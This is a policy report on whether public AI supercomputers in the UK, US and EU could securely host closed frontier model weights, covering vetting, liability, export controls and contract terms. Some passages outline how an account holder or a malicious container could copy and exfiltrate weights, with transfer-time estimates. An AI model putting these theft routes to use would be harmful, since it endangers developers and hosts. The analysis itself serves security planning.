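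The standard would still fall short of SL3. It is designed to separate organisations that share a platform, whereas RAND calls for the machines that hold weights to be used by nobody else. It also deals mainly with threats from outsiders and other users, but a researcher with permission to run a deposited model would be an authorised party. The recommendation to control abnormal traffic is much weaker than a fixed cap on egress. ETSI describes confidential computing, which RAND introduces at SL4, in an annex that is for information only.

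Parts of the standard would be hard to adopt on existing supercomputers. Staff can change how administrators log in, and they can encrypt stored files with some loss of speed, but isolation inside an AI chip depends on what the manufacturer built. ETSI announced the standard in June 2026, long after EuroHPC had chosen the hardware for its current machines, and it is unclear whether any AI factory has adopted it. The gigafactories are better candidates because their operators have not yet installed most of their equipment, and the call refers to relevant industry rules, which could include this standard. EuroHPC JU could also write the standard into future hosting agreements, which would give the AI factories a common technical baseline without a change in the law.

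## Who gets an account, and what is checked?

ETSI's standard does little about researchers who have permission to use a deposited model, so the model's safety would depend heavily on how each programme decides whom to let in. All three programmes check that a project is suitable and that its leader works somewhere eligible. They rely on that leader and on the team members' employers for most of what they know about the rest of the team.

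### Calls and eligibility

The fastest routes to an account are those the AI factories offer to companies. Playground access is intended for start-ups, small firms and beginners, and applicants do not compete for it. EuroHPC JU checks that the applicant is eligible and the project technically feasible, and it can grant access within two working days, according to its *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Fast-lane access is for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, and approval takes up to four working days. Only large-scale applications go to a panel, which judges how innovative the project is and what impact it might have.

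University researchers apply through a separate call, AI for Science, in which experts review each proposal. But EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives access without further evaluation to projects that already have EU research funding.

The table compares the main routes. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour, and a node hour is one whole node running for one hour. The limits for the AI factories come from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025).

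| Route | Computing time | Who judges the application | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories, playground | 5,000 GPU hours, up to 3 months | EuroHPC JU, on eligibility and feasibility only | 2 working days |
| AI factories, fast lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours, up to 3 months | Technical check only | 4 working days |
| AI factories, large scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours, up to a year | Industrial innovation group | 2 weeks after the deadline |
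| AI factories, AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | AI and technical experts | 1 month after the deadline |
| UK, Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours, 3 months | One member of the funder's team | About 1 month |
| UK, AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours, 6 or 12 months | Other applicants | At least 5 weeks |
| NAIRR, research | Depends on the provider | At least two reviewers, then a committee of providers | Up to 3 months |

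Eligibility for the AI factories depends on where the applicant is established or located. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 eligible countries and territories for the machines acquired before 2020, including the UK, Israel, Türkiye and Tunisia but not the United States or China. For the AI calls, the 2025 access policy requires applicants to be in an EU member state or a country associated with one of three EU funding programmes. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects* warns that individual centres may add their own restrictions, which applicants are responsible for checking.

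An eligible proposal to an AI factory can still be rejected if the software would not run well on the machine, reviewers score it too low, or the computing time has run out. Under an earlier AI call (EuroHPC JU, 2024), a proposal needed at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 points in total.

In the UK, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI but does not choose its users. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, runs most of the calls for applications with the science ministry. BriCS's *Applying for Access* also lists a government route for promising start-ups and a small route for Bristol's permanent academic staff. The government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires all projects under the AI Research Resource (AIRR) to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

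The Gateway route is open to UK-based researchers in universities, companies and other organisations. The project leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* explains that a member of the delivery team gives each application a light-touch review, after which it goes into one of three tiers. If there is not enough computing time for the top tier, UKRI chooses partly at random, giving priority to newcomers. UKRI rejects any application that contains a link to an outside website. Applicants provide compliance information on a form that assessors do not score.

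A second open route, Rapid Access, gives up to 20,000 GPU hours to UK-registered small and medium-sized firms, according to BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

Larger projects could use the *AI open access call* until July 2026, which offered up to 8 million GPU hours in total. Academic project leaders had to be at least lecturers. Each applicant had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline was disqualified. Applicants and their reviewers came from different pools, so nobody could improve their own ranking by marking others down. However, a competitor could still read a proposal involving a closed model, which is also a risk with NAIRR's matching committee.

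NAIRR serves researchers and teachers based in the United States. Independent reviewers judge research proposals on their fit with the pilot's focus areas, their readiness and their feasibility, according to a copy of the call on the funding site Granted AI. Projects not already supported by a grant that passed scientific review get an extra check of their merit. The NAIRR Pilot's *Call Instructions* for its first call gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI and named interpretability as an aim, so the study of false statements would have fitted well.

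The NAIRR Pilot also offers easier ways to get access. Researchers can get small start-up allocations within two weeks by submitting a short description, and teachers can request computing time for a class. Since January 2026, the pilot has also offered sandbox projects to anyone interested in exploring AI resources. These run in environments isolated from the main production systems, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*. This is sensible because it keeps the users its staff know least about furthest from other users' work.

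The programmes generally look more closely at applications for more computing time. That makes sense for rationing computing time, but the size of a request is a poor guide to the risk of theft. The researcher's job on four Isambard-AI nodes for six hours uses 96 GPU hours, so the smallest UK grant would cover about a hundred such runs. Copying the weights would take almost no GPU time. If a closed model were available through the ordinary calls, a thief would do best to request a small allocation, which would generally get the least scrutiny.

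### What a university login proves

Isambard-AI handles most logins through MyAccessID, a service run by GÉANT, the organisation behind Europe's research networks. MyAccessID builds on eduGAIN, through which universities worldwide accept one another's logins. Under eduGAIN alone, each university decides which details to release, and many in the UK send only an anonymous code or no consistent set of details. MyAccessID requires certain minimum details, such as a name and an email address, and checks that none are missing. MyAccessID's *FAQ* states that the service covers only login and identity assurance. The computing centre still has to decide what each person may do.

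Identity assurance means how sure the centre can be that an account belongs to the person it names. Research federations commonly grade this with the REFEDS Assurance Framework. Its low level requires someone to state their name and show that they control an email address. The higher levels require stronger evidence, such as an official identity document, but even the highest would establish only who someone is. A separate label certifies that the university updates its records within about a month when someone leaves. MyAccessID's FAQ does not specify which level a computing centre should demand.

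According to the Bristol team's paper, *Exploring the governance requirements for enabling UK DRIs to adopt MyAccessID* (Tom, Izzeldin and Aggarwal, 2025), the service authenticates only a researcher's university email address. The team also says it works for academics but not for people in government, business or research institutes, and is looking for an "identity connector" to cover these groups. National electronic identity schemes might eventually help, but according to the FAQ this is still exploratory.

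Until then, people outside the system get the fallback accounts that Bristol manages itself. BriCS's *AWS IdP of Last Resort Accounts* sets out the steps. The user enters the email address that received the invitation, types in a code sent to that address, registers a second login factor and chooses a password. No step requires an identity document. An attacker who already controlled the mailbox could therefore accept the invitation, receive the code and register their own phone as the second factor. The project leader would have to notice that the wrong person had joined.

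The FAQ also says the teams that deployed MyAccessID, including those at Bristol and Cambridge, have gone through CAF assessments, but it gives no results. A developer would learn nothing about the people using the login system even from a good result.

### Inviting the rest of the team

The UK portal had about 2,000 users across about 900 projects, each with one leader, so leaders had probably added more than half of the users. How leaders add people therefore matters at least as much as how the funder chooses leaders.

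On Isambard-AI, only the project leader can send invitations. By doing so, the leader confirms that they have carried out the required due diligence on the new member and accepts responsibility for that person's actions. BriCS's *Managing awards and projects* describes three safeguards around this:

- The invitation must normally go to an email domain on an approved list, which the allocating body bases on the people named in the original application.
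- Personal addresses such as Gmail are not allowed, because each user accepts the terms on behalf of an employer.
- An unused invitation expires after 30 days.

The domain list keeps out complete strangers, but a large university may have tens of thousands of people on one domain. The leader confirms that due diligence was done, but BriCS's instructions do not specify what it should involve or require proof. Depending on how careful or busy the leader is, the check could range from phoning a referee and consulting the university's export-control office to just recognising the name.

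A removed user can no longer start new sessions, but their existing connections stay open until they expire. In an urgent case, the leader has to ask the centre to block all of the user's access immediately. For a closed model, this should be the default.

The rules have varied across the UK programme. On Dawn, which preceded Zenith in the calls, co-investigators could also invite people, according to Cambridge Research Computing's *PI Dawn Access*.

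In the United States, ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* similarly makes lead researchers responsible for properly vetting the users on their allocations and has them attest that each username belongs to the intended person. ACCESS is separate from NAIRR, but some providers serve both programmes and may well follow the same practice for NAIRR.

### Sanctions, export controls and nationality

None of the three programmes publishes a general ban on users from particular countries, but they do state some restrictions, mostly in the terms that users accept.

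Isambard-AI's terms come closest to screening by nationality. The University of Bristol tells users that special regulations control how nationals of certain countries use the machine. It refers to the UK sanctions list, US export controls and research-security principles, but names no countries. The user's institution is wholly responsible for complying with export-control law, including for the people it gives access to. Users may send and receive data only from locations that they listed in a due diligence assessment and that Bristol or UKRI approved. UKRI also expects projects to follow its Trusted Research and Innovation principles, which cover due diligence on partners in the UK and abroad.

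LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has more explicit rules. Under LUMI's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2026), users declare that they are not on any sanctions list, and the project manager must ensure that no project member is on one. US restrictions also apply, because American suppliers wrote them into their contracts. LUMI's *General Terms of Use* (2026) add that funders and makers of hardware or software may limit access by nationality or affiliation. When these rules took effect in April 2026, LUMI required every user to accept them or lose access.

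CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, also monitors its network to block connections from sanctioned countries. This checks only location, so it would stop a Finnish professor logging in while visiting such a country, but not a citizen of that country working in Helsinki.

Some centres have asked about personal history. An older policy of SNIC, then Sweden's national research computing organisation, included the question "Have you ever resided in Iran?" Anyone who answered yes or was unsure had to consult their organisation's export-control officer before starting. Referring people to someone qualified to judge their case is probably more useful than a blanket ban or a tick-box.

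In the US, the ACCESS policy makes users responsible for working out with their university and the provider whether export-control law restricts them. If NAIRR's providers use the same rule, two of them could reach different conclusions about the same person.

### One student, three programmes

Suppose a professor at an eligible university leads an approved project to study false statements in an open-weight model, and wants a doctoral student to run the experiments. The university employs the student, who is a citizen of a country that is not an ally of the host government but is not on any sanctions list.

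**Isambard-AI.** The professor enters the student's university email address, which is on the approved list because the professor's address is. The student logs in through MyAccessID and accepts the terms, which include a promise that the student has authority to accept them on the university's behalf, an unusual promise for a doctoral student. The student's employment contract matters because Bristol's terms limit extra accounts to employees of institutions named on the award, and many British doctoral students are not employees. The student's nationality could come up in the professor's due diligence, in the university's export-control checks or under Bristol's clause on certain nationals. If nobody raises a concern, the account opens.

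At NAIRR, the reviewers have already approved the project and the committee has chosen a provider. If that provider follows the ACCESS model, the professor vouches for the student, who then works out with the university and the provider whether export controls apply. The answer may depend on the provider's rules, so the student might have faced different questions with another provider.

**AI factories.** The project is eligible for the AI for Science call because of the university's location, regardless of the student's citizenship. On LUMI, the student declares that they are not on any sanctions list, and the project manager must check that this is true. At Vega, the student would submit a data protection form and an SSH key. Another centre could have its own restriction that excludes the student.

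The student would probably get an account in all three programmes. This seems right for research on open models, because anyone can download them and the student's work may be valuable. If the machine held a closed model's weights, the same steps would give an account on it to someone only the professor had assessed.

Rejecting the student because of their nationality would not solve the problem, since the student may be entirely trustworthy and a state that wants the weights can bribe or blackmail a citizen of an allied country. Citizenship might be one reason to look more closely at someone's situation, such as whether a government could put pressure on relatives at home, but it cannot replace checking the individual.

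### What access to weights would need

The existing checks establish reasonably well that the account belongs to someone an institution recognises, that the institution is eligible, and that the project is feasible and, on the larger routes, has scientific merit. A facility hosting closed weights would still want all of this, but it would also need to know four things that the programmes' ordinary checks do not establish.

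The most obvious thing to check is whether the applicant is trustworthy. A professor's recommendation is useful evidence, but the professor wants the work done and may know little about the student's debts or outside contacts. The background checks that RAND recommends at SL3 would go further, but a thorough one could use up much of a three-month Gateway grant and could not fit into the two days that playground access allows.

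The host would also have to ask researchers and scientific reviewers about conflicts of interest, such as consulting for a rival AI company, owning shares in one or having a job offer from one. These ties would matter little in a climate simulation but a great deal in a study of a competitor's unreleased model.

The researcher's device is another weak point. MyAccessID can confirm that a student logged in correctly even if the student's laptop is infected with malware. The TGCC's rule about employer-provided equipment helps only if the employer maintains the equipment properly. To protect closed weights, the host could issue locked-down laptops or have researchers work in a supervised room.

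Finally, people's circumstances change after they join. University logins can show when someone leaves, but not when someone starts consulting for a competitor or runs into financial trouble. UKRI does not limit how many Gateway applications a researcher can make, so someone could use the machine for years through a series of short projects without anyone reconsidering whether they should have access.

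A host could keep much of the existing process as a first stage, with reviewers deciding which studies deserve access. But project leaders would have to lose the power to add people by email. They could nominate a colleague, but someone who did not need that colleague's help with the experiments would decide whether to grant access.

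## Who is in charge, and who would answer for a theft?

Whoever approves access to closed weights also needs the power to withdraw it, and the developer would want to know who pays if someone steals the model. All three programmes divide these responsibilities between several organisations. Their user agreements are written for researchers who run jobs, so a company that only deposits a model is not a party to them.

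### Who controls what

| | NAIRR | Isambard-AI | AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or pays for the hardware | Each provider owns its own | The UK science ministry pays | EuroHPC JU owns it, alone or with partners |
| Who runs it | The provider | The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing | The hosting entity |
| Who sets security rules | Each provider; the Operations Center is to add common requirements | The university and its centre, within government policy | The hosting entity, under general duties in its hosting agreement |
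| Who can cut off users | The provider | The centre, and people outside its team through the kill switches | The hosting entity |
| Who must hear of a breach | Depends on the law and contracts that bind the provider | The data protection regulator, if people's personal data is at risk | The same, plus the national cyber authority where NIS2 applies |
| Who audits | NSF reviews the Operations Center after two years | Bristol planned an independent security assessment | Audits under the hosting agreement cover costs and computing time |

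In an emergency, the organisation that runs the machine matters most because it can act within minutes. Funders have slower powers. NSF can stop funding the Operations Center if it misses its milestones, and may appoint a separate evaluator for NAIRR as a whole, but neither power would help a developer while someone was copying its model from a university cluster.

The duties to report a breach were not designed for model weights. European and British data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk. If an intruder stole a list of users' email addresses and a deposited model, the centre might have to report the theft of the addresses to the regulator but have no similar legal duty to tell the developer about the model. NIS2 covers more kinds of incident, but its deadlines are for telling the authorities.

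### What a developer could claim

If a thief used a researcher's account to copy the weights, the developer could sue the thief for taking a trade secret. But the thief might be anonymous or work for a foreign state, so the developer would probably seek compensation from the host. Whether it got any would depend mainly on what the host had promised.

CEA's user policy for the TGCC makes users responsible for everything done with their accounts and requires them to report any attempted break-in as soon as they can. The English text does not require CEA to tell users about a breach, and it neither accepts nor excludes liability on CEA's part, though the French text takes precedence. The policy forbids administrators to reveal what they see, and users may not take data without its owner's permission. A deliberate theft would therefore clearly break the rules, but the only penalty CEA mentions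 is a ban from the system.

If a user agreement does not mention liability, the general law still applies. Trade secret law in Europe and the United States mainly targets people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose a secret. A centre that suffered a break-in has usually done none of these, so the developer would need to show that the centre broke a contract or a duty of confidence. Suing for negligence in England would also be difficult, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant had taken on responsibility for preventing them.

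A EuroHPC centre has promised EuroHPC JU, in their hosting agreement, that it will protect trade secrets. The developer did not sign that agreement and might be unable to enforce it. In the United States, many NAIRR providers are state universities, which are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. State law determines how far a developer could sue them for breach of contract.

The developer would also have to prove that the leaked copy came from the host rather than from one of the developer's own copies, and the logs that could show this belong to the host. As a precaution, the developer could make tiny changes to the deposited weights so that a leaked copy could be traced, although a careful thief could try to remove the mark by training the model a little further.

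Even a developer that won might not recover much. A leading model could be worth many times as much as all the chips in Isambard-AI. No university could pay that much, and few insurers are likely to cover it at a price a research centre could afford. Valuable paintings lent to museums pose a similar problem, and both the UK and the United States run schemes that promise to compensate the owners. A government could do the same for deposited models, but it would first have to agree on a value with the developer, and the loss would be much harder to verify than a missing painting.

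### Duties to be open

Public programmes ask users to share their work in return for free computing. EuroHPC JU expects AI factory users to acknowledge the machine in publications, contribute to events and submit a report when their allocation ends. Most of these duties would need only a small exemption for a developer depositing a closed model.

| Duty | Conflict with a secret deposit? | Exemption needed |
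|---|---|---|
| Publishing project abstracts and researchers' names (NAIRR) | Some: it shows attackers whom to target | A general abstract, with names held back until the project ends |
| Acknowledging the machine (AI factories) | Hardly any | None, unless the deposit itself is secret |
| Events and final reports (AI factories) | Little | A check for secrets beforehand |
| Making project results open (NAIRR) | Yes, for fine-tuned copies and some activations | Anything that contains the weights or would help someone reconstruct them |
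| Freedom-of-information requests (public hosts) | Little for the weights, more for the contract | Existing legal exemptions |

NSF wants the new NAIRR portal to show people details such as research abstracts, scientific fields and institutions. For the study of false statements, the abstract could describe the method and call the model "a large language model". The host should still assume that attackers will find out where the model is, since the researchers will eventually publish papers about it.

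NSF's reporting rules apply to the organisation that receives the award, so they would bind the Operations Center and not the researchers using NAIRR. The centre must write a public summary at the end of the award. NSF posts this summary exactly as submitted, so the centre would have to leave out anything confidential.

Freedom-of-information laws are less of a threat than they sound. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers public universities, including Bristol, but not information that a university holds only on behalf of someone else. A university that only stored a developer's weights could probably refuse to release them on this basis. That argument would be weaker if the university's own scientists were also studying the model, but the Act also exempts information supplied in confidence if disclosing it would give the supplier grounds to sue. The exemption for commercial interests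 is less secure, because the university must weigh it against the public interest.

Other hosts have comparable protection. US federal law exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and EuroHPC JU can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires their release. US state universities follow their own states' laws. In Texas, for example, a university that wants to withhold a company's information normally has to ask the state attorney general for a ruling.

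A requester is much more likely to obtain parts of the deposit contract, such as its cost to the public or the rules for choosing researchers. A developer might dislike that, but the public has a good claim to know the terms on which a public machine serves a private company. The parties could put the security details in a separate annex, which would be easier to withhold.

### Commercial use and state aid

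A public machine can host a model more easily for independent research than for the model's owner. EU state aid rules restrict public support that favours particular businesses and could distort competition and trade between member states. Access through EuroHPC JU's calls is free, so a company that used it to improve its own product would receive a valuable benefit.

State aid rules apply to national money but generally not to money that EU bodies manage centrally. The same experiment could therefore raise a state aid problem if it used a country's share of a supercomputer's time, but not if it used the EU's share.

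The size of a deposit is unlikely to be the obstacle. Under the European Commission's rules for research facilities, commercial use can count as a minor side activity if it takes up no more than 20% of yearly capacity. A deposit running on four nodes would use about 0.3% of a machine the size of Isambard-AI. A few research teams would not reach the limit, though a public chatbot with millions of users could.

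The UK has its own subsidy law, which lets a business receive up to £315,000 over three financial years with few formalities. If a GPU hour is worth £2, running a model on four Isambard-AI nodes all year uses about £280,000 of computing. If all of that counted as a subsidy to the developer, it would exceed the limit early in the second year. The computing probably would not count if independent researchers chose the experiments and published the results for everyone. The developer could pay the market price for any work it did itself.

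Payments to developers need similar care, because a public body that paid well above a fair price for a deposit could be subsidising the developer. The United States has no general equivalent of state aid law, but federal grant rules generally stop universities from using equipment bought with an award to undercut private companies' prices. This could matter if a centre charged a developer for hosting.

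### Export control

US export controls no longer have a category for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created one, 4E091, in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau added that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The repeal removed 4E091, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

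A US developer can therefore probably send weights to Bristol, or to the EuroHPC supercomputer in Barcelona, without a licence. It would still have to check for sanctioned people and prohibited uses, such as weapons development. The November rule's new licence requirements cover chips, including those in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. They would affect a European host only if it had such customers or planned to take them on.

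This freedom could end suddenly, because the Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular product by sending one company a letter. On 12 June 2026 it did this to Anthropic for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody. The law firm calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

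About two weeks later, Commerce let named "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days of restrictions and a review of the national security concerns that Miller (2026) described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the final letter covered exports, transfers within a country and access by foreign nationals.

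If Bristol had been hosting Fable 5, nearly all of its staff and users would have been foreign nationals under the order. The weights would already have been in Britain, but Anthropic could hardly have sent an update or approved a new researcher without risking a violation. It might well have asked Bristol to stop all work on the model. Public hosting is supposed to protect researchers from suddenly losing access, but it might not have done so here.

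It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a reply from the model is probably not an export, because someone who only sends prompts never receives the underlying technology. But it accepts that access to the weights probably is an export. An article on the legal site Lawfare likewise describes weights as the best fit for export control powers. Weights deposited abroad are therefore more exposed to a future order than an API on the developer's own servers.

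Hosting the model in the US would avoid sending it abroad, but US law can also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreigners for this purpose. If the Commerce Department reimposed export controls on a model's weights, the doctoral student from the previous section might need a licence to read them, even at an American university.

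The SL3 rule that users cannot read the weights would help here. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not count as a release unless the technology is revealed. A student who runs instructions on a protected system and receives only approved results would have a good argument that no export took place, but an administrator who opened the files would not.

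Encryption can also keep storage abroad from counting as an export. An existing exception generally covers technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, provided that the encryption meets certain standards and the data is not deliberately stored in certain countries. The exception could cover a backup in Bristol if only the developer had the key. It is less likely to cover a working copy, because the weights must be decrypted to run the model on ordinary chips.

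### What a deposit contract would need

The contract should include the developer and the host, and bind the researchers' universities through matching agreements. The funder would also have to sign if it promised compensation. Some of the terms are fairly straightforward:

- The host keeps to an agreed security level, such as SL3, with a list of specific measures. An independent assessor checks them before the weights arrive and after any major change.
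- The host reports a suspected theft to the developer within 24 hours, preserves the logs and lets outside investigators examine them.
- The developer keeps its rights in the weights and in any fine-tuned copy, while the researchers own their findings.
- If a court or government demands the weights, the host tells the developer where the law allows and gives it time to object.
- If an export order arrives, the host pauses only the access that the order forbids, and the developer applies for any licence needed to resume it.
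- The parties agree on a limit to the host's liability and on who compensates the developer above that limit.

The right to stop research is harder to settle. A developer must be able to halt access quickly if it suspects a theft, but it could also use that power against a team about to publish embarrassing results. One compromise is to let either side suspend access immediately for a stated security reason, and have an independent panel decide within a few days whether to continue the suspension. The panel would need members who understand both security and the research, and who have no financial ties to the developer.

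Publication raises the same conflict. A developer could reasonably get 30 days to check a paper for weights or technical secrets, but should not be able to remove a finding because it makes the model look unsafe. If a researcher found that the model often outputs statements that its internal activations represent as false, the developer could ask the researcher to leave out the exact activation values, but the paper would still report the result. The independent panel could settle disputes about what counts as a secret.

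The contract also has to cover the end of the deposit, when the host would need to delete every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions. If the host had encrypted all of them, destroying the keys would make any forgotten copy unreadable. The researchers may still need the model afterwards if someone challenges their results, so the developer should agree to keep that version for a few years and allow supervised checks.

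## Could the ordinary service hold closed weights today?

On the published evidence, none of the three ordinary services reaches SL3, the lowest level that makes sense for holding closed frontier weights. They could reasonably hold less valuable secrets, and some of their machines probably already do. The main obstacles are features that make the machines useful for open research, such as letting thousands of people run their own software and download large files.

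### The eight tests applied

The table compares each programme with the SL3 requirements. "Not published" means no public rule covers the requirement for the whole programme, although individual NAIRR providers and EuroHPC centres may have good rules of their own.

| Test | NAIRR | Isambard-AI | AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of users | Not met: providers' machines normally serve many organisations | Not met: projects share the machine and its storage | Not met: scientists and companies share the machines |
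| Control of code | Not met: researchers run their own code, with no common limit on output | Not met: users install whatever they need | Not met: users run their own code, with no common limit on output |
| Control of egress | Not published | Not met: users routinely copy out large files | Not published |
| Encryption | Not published | Partly met: logins are encrypted, but work on the machine itself was unfinished in 2024 | Not published |
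| Administrator access | Not published | Partly met: roles are temporary, but no known rule requires several people to approve a copy | Not published; not met at the TGCC |
| Physical site | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Monitoring | Not published | Partly met: an outside company watches around the clock, but no known alert covers bulk transfers | Not published; partly met at the TGCC |
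| Vetting with accountability | Not met: no general background checks | Not met: project leaders vouch for their teams | Not met: no general background checks |

Isambard-AI has more definite marks than the others mainly because its designers published more, so the table is not a ranking. Centres rarely publish how they guard their buildings, and the University of Bristol mentions only "rigorous security defences" around the containers that house Isambard-AI. A developer could ask for the missing details in confidence. The "not met" cells are harder to change, because most of them follow from the purpose of the service.

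SL3 requires machines that serve only one organisation, but a shared supercomputer is built to serve many. A project could keep other projects' jobs off its nodes, but the weights would still be on storage that every project uses.

RAND would accept researchers running their own code if a cap limited how much data could leave, but Isambard-AI's users need to take out a lot. The centre makes no backups and may delete a project's files 30 days after the project ends, so users have to copy out whatever they want to keep. Each project gets up to 200 tebibytes of shared storage, according to BriCS's *How Isambard works*, which is enough for about 220 copies of a one-terabyte model. RAND's example cap for a model of that size would be at most one gigabyte a year, which would make the service useless to most of its users.

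Accountability is weak too. Except for claims about personal data, the University of Bristol's standard terms limit its total liability to £1,000, a twenty-fifth of the price of one of the machine's chips. The terms also make the user's institution cover third-party claims that arise from its use of the machine. If a developer sued Bristol because a researcher's account had leaked a model, Bristol could try to recover the cost from the researcher's university. A special contract could replace these terms, but that would no longer be the ordinary service.

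### The case for hosting closed models now

Companies already use these machines for work they would not want to lose. The UK government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme gives the start-ups it funds dedicated access to Isambard-AI. According to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), one company, Doubleword, runs models on the machine for 90–95% less than other leading providers. Another, Prima Mente, is using its allocation to build biological models for research on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and ALS.

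Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre, does not say which of these models are secret, and Doubleword may well be running open-weight ones. But a company that spends months training a specialised model will often want to keep the weights private. The standard terms forbid commercial use, so the start-ups presumably have separate agreements, which could include better protection. "Dedicated access" might mean that the start-ups get their own nodes, or only that the programme reserves computing time for them.

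Cosine, another company in the programme, is training what may be a more ambitious model. Hazell calls it a frontier coding model, and British institutions including BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are helping to shape it. Hazell reports that Cosine is using UK computing power but does not name the machine. If the machine is Isambard-AI, the ordinary service or something close to it may already hold weights that banks and defence companies intend to rely on.

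The best European example is Cyfronet in Kraków, which will host the GAIA AI factory. Cyfronet told Interface that each customer gets an agreed amount of computing power and fully separated storage, and that it has measures to stop users from reaching each other's environments. It holds an ISO 27001 certificate and one from TISAX, the car industry's scheme for assessing information security. Start-ups already train their own health and space models on its machines. GAIA had not opened when Interface published its report in July 2026, so this experience comes from Cyfronet's existing systems.

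A model behind the frontier also needs less protection than the newest one. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, a criminal gains little by stealing a closed one. The study of false statements might work almost as well on a model that its developer has retired. The developer would still have to consider whether the old weights reveal techniques used in its current models, but it might accept SL2 for the old weights.

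Isambard-AI's access controls may be better than those of some AI companies. Its login certificates expire after 12 hours, its administrators need hardware keys, and people outside the team can cut off an intruder. If most employees at a young company can download the weights to a laptop, it could well be easier to steal them from there. The comparison is hard to check because companies seldom describe their defences in as much detail as Bristol has.

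A project could also add its own protection, as Bristol's terms expect of anyone doing OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work. The team could admit only three people, request whole nodes, and encrypt the weights with a key it keeps off the shared storage. The files would then stay encrypted on disk and in transit to the nodes, even if the centre had not finished encrypting its own systems. This would probably stop a curious user or a careless leak, but it would not stop the three team members, who need the key to run the model, or an administrator who can read a running node's memory.

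### Why start-ups are weak evidence

The ordinary service lacks the barrier that SL3 requires between outside researchers and deposited weights, because a user who can load a model file can usually copy it. A start-up doesn't normally need this barrier, because its researchers work for the company that owns the model.

The attackers differ as well. Few people outside the field would want a model of Parkinson's disease, but an intelligence service might spend years trying to steal a leading general-purpose model. Bristol designed its machine for the OFFICIAL tier, which Alam and colleagues describe in terms of baseline controls and managed risks for an academic environment. That was a sensible aim for open research, but closed weights could attract attackers that the designers had little reason to plan for, and the machine's other users would share some of the risk.

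Some of the intended customers have doubts about security. Six of Interface's ten interviewees raised concerns about protecting their intellectual property, and three wanted isolation that could withstand an independent audit. One start-up had bought its own machines, mainly to save money but also to protect its data, which it said made up as much as 95% of the company's value. It thought audits by specialist security firms would make public centres much more attractive.

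### Many users and their own code

Isambard-AI's best defences control who can log in, but close to 4,000 people can do so legitimately. NAIRR is open to an even wider range of institutions. *NAIRR Program*, a guide from Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre (ALCF), lists universities, non-profits, start-ups, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies. An attacker who takes over a legitimate user's account is already inside the system and needs only a way to reach another project's files.

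Once logged in, users can run almost any software. BriCS does not install applications for them because their needs vary too much. It encourages them to use containers instead, and they can download a ready-made container from a public website and run it without an administrator's approval. Any malicious code hidden in the container runs with that user's permissions.

If the researcher studying false statements downloads and runs an infected container for plotting activations, the container can read any deposited weights that the researcher's account can read. The attacker does not need a flaw in the operating system or a stolen password. Scanning containers for known malware would help, but it could miss code written for this one theft.

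The centre also lets users act as administrators inside their containers, which many installation programs require. This does not give them control of the node, but it exposes more of the operating system to attack. Security researchers have found serious flaws in Linux through this kind of feature. Malicious code could probably also send the weights out over a job's internet connection. BriCS lists uploading files to an outside location as one way to move them between projects.

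### How quickly a model could leave

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, half as much as the two-byte version in the earlier examples. A four-bit copy would take up half a terabyte.

| Speed of the transfer | Full model (1 terabyte) | Four-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
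| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

Bristol's outside link could carry 20 gigabits a second in April 2024, and Williams and Alam expected an upgrade to 200. Even at one gigabit a second, a transfer of the weights could start after the researchers leave for the day and finish before midnight.

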